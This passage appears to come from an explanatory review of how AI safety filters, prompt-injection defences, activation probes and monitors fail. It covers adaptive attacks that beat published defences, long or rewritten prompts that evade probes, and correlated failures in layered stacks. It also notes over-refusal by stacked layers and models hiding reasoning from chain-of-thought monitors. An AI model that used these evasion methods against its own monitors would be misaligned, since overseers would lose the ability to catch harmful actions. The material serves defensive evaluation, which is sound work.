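Removing the randomness cut the number of behaviours exposed under SAGE by 44 to 100%, compared with 17 to 38% under SelfDefend and 12 to 24% without a defence. On the largest model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could be due to chance. Lowering the temperature may also change how readily a model complies, though the undefended runs partly control for that.

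A third defence, LLM Self Defense, has the protected model check its own answer in a second step. It was less sensitive to the change than SAGE on all three models the researchers tested it on. They conclude that developers should separate the check from the answer and make its verdict fixed. This removes one source of leakage but doesn't guarantee a stronger defence. At temperature 1, for example, SelfDefend exposed 21 behaviours on Gemma, while SAGE exposed 12.

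A fixed verdict also protects only against repeats of the same text. When Zhang and colleagues sent Llama Guard 3 the same disguised request 100 times for each of 100 behaviours, ten behaviours passed every time, 86 never passed and four passed some of the time. When they replaced the disguise with 100 random alterations of the letters, the share of texts that passed fell from 13.2% to 2.6%, but the number of behaviours that got through at least once rose from 14 to 53. Each of those 53 got through between 1 and 41 times, most commonly once.

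Many of the requests that passed the filter still failed, because Llama 3.1 8B itself refused most of the altered requests. It gave a harmful answer for only 16 of the 53 behaviours. Paraphrases worked much better, eliciting 52 behaviours, compared with 5 when the researchers repeated the plain request unchanged. The same filter can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on whether the tester varies the text. Standardising the text before filtering it is not an easy fix, since all 100 altered versions of each request were still distinct after Zhang and colleagues removed differences in capital letters and spacing.

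### How many of the answers were useful?

The counts above include answers that would help nobody. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, which also served as their judge, grade each success against SAGE by whether it contained specific, usable detail. By that standard, the number of behaviours elicited fell from 67 to 24 on Llama 8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen, from 15 to 1 on Gemma and from 22 to 6 on the larger Llama. More than half of the successful answers on Llama 8B were structured like answers but had no real content. The mix was similar without SAGE on the three models with enough data to compare, so grading lowers the totals without obviously favouring the defended or undefended models.

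The smaller counts are unstable. A second run on Gemma elicited 8 behaviours instead of 15. The researchers found an error in their programming disguise partway through, and correcting it lowered the count on Llama 8B from 67 to about 60. They checked the judge against one author's labels for 100 answers, none of which came from these four models or from repeated attempts. They didn't measure how often each defence blocks harmless requests, which a developer would need to know before choosing one.

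### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Filters learn from examples, so a test that resembles those examples can overstate how well the filters work. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which put the request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

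These figures count a filter as correct both when it catches a harmful prompt and when it allows a harmless one. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that allowed everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. We can use Young's other totals to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter caught, but only as a range, because Young doesn't report the results for the ten harmless new prompts separately.

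| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
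| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best filters caught far fewer harmful prompts in the new set. For the other three, most or all of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in the mix of prompts. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy but caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, roughly one in five.

Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder to classify or less clearly harmful. One of the paper's examples, a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, would seem innocent to most people. Two sets of prompts are also too few to show whether detection falls gradually or abruptly as prompts become less familiar.

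Two filters also sometimes failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Young tested every filter with the same new prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead studies a particular defence and keeps changing the attack based on the results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, including prompt defences, filters and specially trained models. They developed the attacks through automated search, machine learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

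Ten of the defences address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The table shows the results for the prompt defences and filters among those eight, first against a fixed, well-known attack and then against an automated search that could try up to 800 versions per scenario.

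| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | Median queries to first success (Gemini) | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
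| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |

In the first row, the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini rose from 0% to 75% with no added defence. The adaptive attack was much stronger against everything, so a large rise doesn't show that a defence collapsed. A fairer measure of a defence is how much it lowers the adaptive attack's success rate. On Gemini, spotlighting lowered that rate by one percentage point and PIGuard lowered it by 29.

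With PIGuard in place, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some defences appear to have protected GPT-5 Mini better, but Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and say that its results vary a lot between runs. They expect a more extensive search to produce high attack success rates against GPT-5 Mini too.

### A cliff, or a mistake in the first test?

A fixed attack and an adaptive one give only two points on a curve, so a jump between them can't show whether the curve is steep. The number of queries that successful attacks needed is more informative. On Gemini with spotlighting, half of the successful attacks needed no more than 14 queries, which is less than 2% of the way along a linear axis from 1 to 800 but about 40% of the way along a logarithmic one. Without any defence, the median was 13, so if the curve has a cliff, the undefended model has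 one in nearly the same place.

Nasr and colleagues also describe how their attacks improved during training. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key, the attack scored poorly until it found a few partial successes, then improved rapidly. Scores rose more smoothly against the other defences. A sudden breakthrough is worse for a defender because the early failures give little warning.

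The larger problem was how people interpreted the first tests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that fixed tests measured resistance to known attacks, and that readers mistook this for resistance to attackers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also retested published defences with adaptive attacks, describes its results as the outcome of a harder test rather than a correction of the original papers. Both points are fair, because the original figures can be accurate for the attacks tested and still poorly predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

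Adaptive attacks don't always produce such a large rise. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences on Qwen3 4B and found that the average success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

*AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that examines what caused each action an agent proposes. Its developers' adaptive attack succeeded in about 7% of 61 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 and 10% on Llama. Raising the attack's query limit from 200 to 500 didn't increase the success rate on Gemini, though it did for other defences. These results are better evidence than a single fixed test, but 7% is only four scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%, and an outside team might find a better attack.

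Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get around the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, written by hand, and say that an optimised one might do better. The approach also covers only harmful actions. A rule about which emails an agent may send can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon. Refusal training and filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are still needed for that.

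## How do monitors fail when conditions change?

Like filters, monitors usually compare a score with a threshold, so they have to trade off missed attacks against false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without its false-positive rate. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate, for instance at 1%, and report the share of attacks the monitor catches.

In practice, the developer collects a sample of harmless activity, scores it, and sets the threshold t at the score that only a share α of the sample exceeds. The detection rate is then

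detection rate = share of attacks with s(x) > t

where s(x) is the score of activity x. The share α has to be small because attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real ones, so more than 99% of alarms are false.

Both rates hold only for traffic like the developer's samples. In the invented example below, harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and attack scores follow one with mean 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33. Then all scores move by the same amount, as they might if users switched from chatting to programming.

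| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% |
| 0 | 1% | 75% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% |
| −2 | under 0.001% | 9% |

A developer would soon notice the flood of alarms in the first row. The failures in the last two rows are more dangerous because the monitor raises fewer alarms, which is harder to notice. Detection fails more abruptly when the attack scores vary less. If their standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 1, a downward shift of 1 would cut the detection rate from over 99% to about 5%.

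Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well thresholds carry over to real traffic. They took detectors that read a model's internal activations, set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% of these prompts on Llama 3 8B, 23.6% on Llama 2 7B, 25.2% on Vicuna 7B and 27.2% on Mistral 7B.

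With the same threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2, averaged over 12 kinds of attack. It did not keep false alarms to the intended 5% on real traffic, so quoting the two figures together would be misleading. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but it also exposed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed.

### A probe that ranks prompts well and blocks no attacks

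A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers often summarise the performance of a probe or other detector by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would be 0.98 in every row of the invented example above.

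*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests a probe on the middle layer of Vicuna 7B. The probe distinguished 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless counterparts with an AUC of 0.933. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of general instructions, it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests. The researchers then ran an automated search three times for each request to find ordinary-sounding opening sentences that would get it past both the probe and the model's refusals. The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts this produced, and 73% of them led to harmful answers, compared with 74% when the model had no added defence.

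The attack lowered the probe's score by 66.4 points on average. The highest score among the attacked prompts was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have helped. The probe was already flagging 26% of the harmless counterparts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.933 corresponds to a detection rate of about 93% when the false-positive rate is 26%, but only 42% when it is 1%. The 89% detection rate therefore overstates how well the probe would have done within its intended false-positive limit, even with no attacker.

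The search kept only prompts that passed the probe, so the zero means the search found such a prompt for every request. But the probe also blocked only 30 of 700 prompts from searches aimed at other defences or at the bare model. The change in the form of the requests seems to have been enough to defeat it.

The probe appeared to do better on Llama 2 7B, where it blocked about half of the attacked prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed without it. The search had found no way past the probe for these requests, but even with no defence, the attack had succeeded on only one of them.

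### Long inputs

A monitor that combines scores from every token has difficulty detecting a short attack inside a very long input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind dealt with this while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and set the thresholds on other short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with harmful requests hidden in computer code. For comparison, they asked three Gemini models to classify the same prompts.

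| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how to weight tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
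| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The probe averages its scores across all tokens, which explains the failures in both directions. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, the surrounding code scores −1 per token, and the threshold is 0. The average stays above the threshold until the prompt contains 500 tokens of code, and then the probe misses the attack. The amount of code needed to hide an attack depends on the attack's length and scores.

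Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token has a chance q of setting off the alarm by accident, independently of the others, the false-positive rate for a prompt of n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, with harmless tokens in place of attacks. If q is one in a million, the rate is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

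The ten-token window is short enough to keep a brief attack from being diluted, but long enough to smooth out single odd tokens. Once the developers knew about the failure, they could also fix it by training the attention probe on long prompts. This cut missed long attacks to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

The fix for length didn't prevent failures under other changes. The window probe missed 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the rewritten ones.

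A single overall score would have made the problem easy to overlook. Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into one weighted average that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted error was only 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the window probe. The weighting is reasonable for a service with few attackers, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can make every attack long.

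The tests used only short and very long prompts, so they can't show how steeply detection falls in between. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested more lengths on a different task, using artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Seven language models acted as monitors, checking whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. Each monitor saw two runs of the same session, with the other customer's data changed between them, and was told to compare the answers.

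Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean sessions passed, so guessing scores 50%. The average score across the seven models declined smoothly as the sessions got longer, but only two models got worse, by up to 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved. A developer who relied on the average would therefore underestimate five models and greatly overestimate two.

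Problems can also be harder to spot when the evidence is spread over several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a full human review of conversations with a food-ordering agent. The more a problem depended on several turns, the less often the judge caught it. These were service faults, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety monitors.

### One average, five attacks

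Even when the monitored model and the kind of harm stay the same, detection can depend almost entirely on which attack is used. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) provides the clearest example, in its reanalysis of a public collection of attacks on AI agents. In these attacks, the agent loads a file of task instructions that contains hidden orders to steal data.

The collection presents the malicious orders in several ways, called templates. An automated judge recorded whether the agent flagged the orders as suspicious and whether the attack succeeded. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without added defences. Letters replace the original template names, and the last row is calculated from the others.

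| Template | Runs | Flagged | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100 | 99% | 0% |
| D | 20 | 45% | 0% |
| E | 90 | 6.7% | 87.8% |
| All | 300 | 68.0% | 26.3% |

All 79 successful attacks used template E, and differences between templates account for 83% of the variance in success. On average, as the last row shows, the agent notices about two thirds of attacks and roughly one in four succeeds, but neither figure is close to the result for any single template. The averages mostly reflect how often each template appears in the collection. Without E, the agent would have flagged 94% of attacks and none would have succeeded. An attacker who used only E would have succeeded 88% of the time.

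The 68% also overstates how much protection Claude's flags would have provided. Bhatti and Vaddina report that 82.3% of the 96 unflagged runs succeeded, which accounts for all 79 successes. Stopping every run that Claude flagged would have stopped 204 runs and prevented no harm. Across all five models in the collection, only one of the 269 flagged runs succeeded. As with the probe on Llama 2, most of the attacks a monitor detects can be ones that would have failed anyway. A better measure of protection is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a monitor stops, which was zero for Claude.

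There are several reasons not to read the table as a direct test of monitors:

- The flag is the agent's own remark that something looks suspicious. A separate monitor might have noticed template E.
- The judge recorded the flag and the outcome in the same response, so one judgement may have influenced the other. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means that the model was grading itself.
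- Each template always carried the same malicious orders, and the templates covered different kinds of task. The wording, the orders or the task could explain why E worked.
- Some runs involved several turns and others only one, and the researchers could not match them across templates. Over the whole collection, attacks succeeded in 70% of multi-turn runs and 23% of single-turn runs.

The 300 runs are therefore repeats of five attacks. They show that an average can hide an almost complete failure, but five attacks are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

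Which templates went unflagged most often also varied by model. GPT-5.4 flagged template E in about 23% of runs and template C in only about 3%, although Claude had flagged C 99% of the time. Bhatti and Vaddina checked the drop for GPT-5.4 using a fixed list of words that suggest suspicion instead of the judge, and found the same pattern. A developer who tested one model and then replaced it with the other would have the wrong list of dangerous templates.

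### Attacks unlike the training examples

Gradual changes in attackers' habits may do little damage to a monitor. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a detector built on Llama 3.2 3B as new attacks appear. Trained only on the first month's data, the detector caught 98.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.8%, but the difference is within the older detector's 2-point margin of error. The comparison holds the false-positive rate at 1%, so it doesn't show whether an old threshold would still produce that rate.

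Completely new categories of request are harder for monitors. Bhatti and Vaddina trained classifiers to predict from the text of a request whether a particular model would give a harmful answer. The average AUC over 44 models was 0.86 on test requests from the same categories as the training requests, and 0.65 on test requests from categories that were not in the training data.

They found a similar problem with a classifier that read agents' logs to predict whether a hidden instruction would cause harm. On new tasks, its AUC rose from 0.72 just before the malicious text appeared to 0.81 once the text was visible. On new tasks with new kinds of attack, the AUC was about 0.70 at both points, so seeing the malicious text no longer helped. The classifier had probably learned to recognise particular attacks.

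Narrow instructions can create the same kind of blind spot. In one of Xu's tests, the monitors compared two runs but looked only at the information the user had requested. They caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Telling them to react to any difference raised detection of the other leaks to 90.4%, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. An average over both kinds of leak would depend on the proportion of each in the test, just as the averages for Claude depend on the mix of templates.

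### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Monitors that read a reasoning model's chain of thought work only if the text contains the reasoning that matters and a reader can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking both conditions by using a language model to grade the text's legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models of the time scored highly on these measures when given difficult tests.

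A developer could use such scores to notice that a new training method is making the reasoning harder to monitor, possibly before any monitor starts missing attacks. But the scores don't measure how often a monitor catches attacks, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests with models that deliberately try to avoid detection. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also leaves open how much monitorability is enough for safety.

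That paper discusses two ways monitorability could decline. Training might gradually change what models write, especially if they learn that somebody is reading it. Or a developer could switch to a design that does some of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Regular measurements could catch the gradual change, but a switch of design could simultaneously weaken every monitor that relies on written reasoning.

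## Do several layers turn a cliff into a slope?

Developers stack filters, prompt defences and monitors so that an attack has to get past every layer. Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the one before it.

The case for stacking layers is that their failure rates multiply when they fail for unrelated reasons. If two such layers each miss 10% of attacks, the second misses a tenth of those that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add no protection.

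### The joint miss rate

When two layers check the same input, the chance that both miss an attack is exactly

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged, so it holds however the layers work. For two layers that each miss 10%, it gives 1% when ρ is 0, 6.4% when ρ is 0.6, and 10% when ρ is 1.

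If both layers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second layer stops a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the attacks that the first misses. In the example, that share is 90% if the layers are independent and 36% if the correlation is 0.6.

When each layer rarely fails, even a small correlation between their failures can greatly raise the joint failure rate. Two layers that each miss 1% of cases jointly miss 0.01% if their failures are independent, but 0.11% if the correlation is 0.1. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes the same point about protective equipment, noting that even an unlikely event that disables both barriers can cause most of the joint failures when each barrier rarely fails by itself.

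Rough corrections for correlation can mislead. *CivicShield* (2026), a layered design for government chatbots, multiplies the layers' miss rates, then adjusts the result with a rule of thumb because some layers rely on the same understanding of the text. For the example above, that rule gives 4.0% instead of 6.4%, if its correlation factor means the same as ρ.

Layers can fail together without sharing any mechanism, because some behaviours are harder to protect than others. Suppose that, for any given behaviour, two layers have the same miss rate and miss independently. The rate at which both miss is then the square of the average miss rate, plus the variance in miss rate between behaviours. If the misses are spread evenly, as in the invented system A, a second layer cuts the rate from 10% to 1%. If they are concentrated in ten behaviours that always get through, as in system B, a second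 layer with the same ten weaknesses does not lower the rate.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a decades-old experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

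### Multiplication makes the curve steeper

Independent layers can turn a slope into a cliff. Suppose each layer's miss rate rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% as attackers' effort goes from 0 to 100.

| Effort | One layer | Five independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% |
| 80 | 80% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Five layers are safer than one at every level of effort below 100, but they lose two thirds of their protection in the last fifth of the range. If all five missed exactly the same attacks, their combined curve would be the same straight line as one layer's.

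Suppose each layer blocks every attack up to some level of effort and none beyond it. Attacks then succeed only once they can break the strongest layer, so the stack has a cliff at that layer's breaking point. Adding a stronger layer moves the cliff to a higher level of effort but doesn't turn it into a slope. As with a single measure, the average attack success rate across many behaviours can still rise gradually if the stack breaks at different levels of effort for different behaviours.

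Layers can nevertheless give developers the warning they lose when a safety measure fails all at once. A developer who records which layer stops each attack may see the weaker layers fail while the strongest still holds, but one who tracks only the attacks that get through every layer would see no warning until the last layer failed.

### Seven layers around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how layers fail together. They put seven layers around Vicuna 7B: an 8-billion-parameter filter model, two activation probes (including the one that blocked no attacked prompts), two filters that check for unusual text, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a wrapper that takes a vote over several altered copies of each request. They then attacked 100 behaviours using the automated search from the previous section, which they ran three times.

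The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Tailors a separate prompt to each layer | Whether the same behaviours get past both layers |
| Shared prompts | Sends the same prompt to both layers | Whether both layers miss the same input, as in the formula |
| Assembled stack | Attacks all the layers together | What the attacker can achieve against the whole system |

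These can differ widely. For example, an attacker might be able to elicit the same behaviour despite either of two layers alone, but only with prompts that the other layer would catch.

For shared behaviours, the 15 pairs of layers that didn't include the filter model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't by themselves show that the layers share weaknesses, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search twice against Vicuna with no added layers, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62. The three estimates behind this baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and no pair of layers exceeded it by more than 0.026, which is well within its uncertainty.

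Most of the association came from differences in how easily the attack succeeded on each behaviour against the undefended model. Controlling for this reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the same adjustment removed only 34%. The attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviours on that model, too few for a reliable baseline.

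The 800 shared prompts, drawn from all the searches, produced an even more misleading figure. One probe and one text filter had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, while the filter model blocked 786 prompts. A developer who saw only the correlation could conclude that the probe and the text filter had the same blind spot, when neither did anything against this attack.

Finally, the researchers attacked whole stacks of layers. The table compares the results with a prediction, which is the share of behaviours for which the attacks on the separate layers all succeeded.

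| Stack | No added layers | Best single layer | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 74% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna, without the filter model | 74% | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama 2, without the filter model | 14.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The filter model provided nearly all the protection in the seven-layer stack. Without it, the other six layers together did 7 points better on Vicuna than the best of them alone, less than half the predicted improvement. On Llama 2, they did no better than the best single layer. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

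Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the layers, but luck in the search probably explains much of it. The prediction counts a behaviour only if every separate search succeeded, and any search can fail by chance. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that two searches against the undefended model would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, which is 7 points below the rate for one search even with no layers present. The gaps for the four pairs of layers were 7 to 9 points. One pair consisted of the two text filters, which blocked almost nothing and so had little effect that could interact. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests layers separately and combines the results will overestimate how well the stack works.

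The layers did clearly interact on harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, while the seven-layer stack refused 83. For 23 of those 83, no layer had caused a refusal when tested separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a test of excessive refusal, too many for it to be useful.

### The best layer depends on the attack

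Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a different attack on Vicuna, in which a language model read the replies and reworded its requests.

| Added layer | ASR, automated search | ASR, rewording attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter model | 3% | 19% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The rewording attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget, which probably explains its lower success rate against the undefended model. The smaller budget can't explain why it did so much better than the automated search against the filter model. Anyone who tested only the automated search would have kept the filter and dropped the prompt, although the prompt was the better defence against rewording.

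The study's best evidence for layers is that the filter and the prompt failed against different attacks, so a stack with both would offer some protection against either. The same result shows how a stack can have a hidden cliff. If six layers do little against one attack and the seventh does little against another, seven layers can protect about as well as none when the attacker changes method.

### Rules and language models

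In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared layers that work in very different ways, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them labeled "block". One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict. The table shows two pairs of layers, both of which include Claude Opus.

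| Pair | Separate miss rates | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

The rules and the judge missed 7 of the 560 actions together, close to what multiplication predicts. The two judges missed 29 together, nearly five times the prediction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. (Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered nearly half the batches.)

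The last column answers a practical question: how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate? If g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, the number is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For example, if three layers each miss 10% of cases and all three miss the same 1%, they count as two independent layers. Layers that always fail together count as one layer if their miss rates are equal, and as somewhat more than one if the rates differ.

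Across all pairs, the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1 layers, while two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge paired with each of the other four was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

These figures depend partly on what counts as a miss. The judges could refer an action to a human, and GPT-5.5 did so for 47 of the 560. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch, as in the table, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Yang found that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, so a developer with nobody to review referrals should count them as misses.

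Yang doesn't claim to have shown that rules and judges are independent. Seven joint misses are too few to show that, and the 95% interval for the rules and Opus runs from 1.7 to 2.5 layers. On another team's collection of commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete coupling and independence.

A layer can also be weak even if its errors are independent of the other layer's. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from areas they were not designed for, such as cloud accounts. With independent errors, a layer with that miss rate would only roughly halve the number of attacks that get past the other layer.

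Improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but every combination of three judges had already caught the additional cases.

The test's largest limitation is that nobody was trying to beat the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. If that attacker learns nothing about Claude Opus, the joint miss rate rises from 1.3% to 10.5%, the miss rate for Opus alone. An attacker who also adapts to Opus could raise it further. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a layered pipeline that had stopped existing attacks was much weaker against an attack designed for the whole pipeline. Production filter cascades therefore need their own tests.

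### How much can a correlated layer add?

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second layer helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through, so it can still be useful when the two layers' misses are positively correlated. Two layers with a joint miss rate of 6.4% are better than one that misses 10%, provided the extra cost and false alarms are acceptable.

Panels of language-model judges show both the benefit and its limit. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much independent evidence as

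n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. It still outperformed every individual judge. At that correlation, however, the formula can never exceed 1/0.36, or 2.8, however many judges join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. Such panels combine votes, whereas a safety stack usually blocks an action if any layer objects, so the effective number of judges doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. But the items that every judge gets wrong would also get through a stack of those judges.

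Choosing different models may help less than it seems. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors, and that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Together with Yang's results, these findings suggest that a developer with one language-model filter usually gains more from adding a competent layer that works differently than from adding another language model.

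### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Dung and Mai apply the argument to methods for making future, highly capable AI systems safe. They consider seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- The technique costs more than developers will pay.
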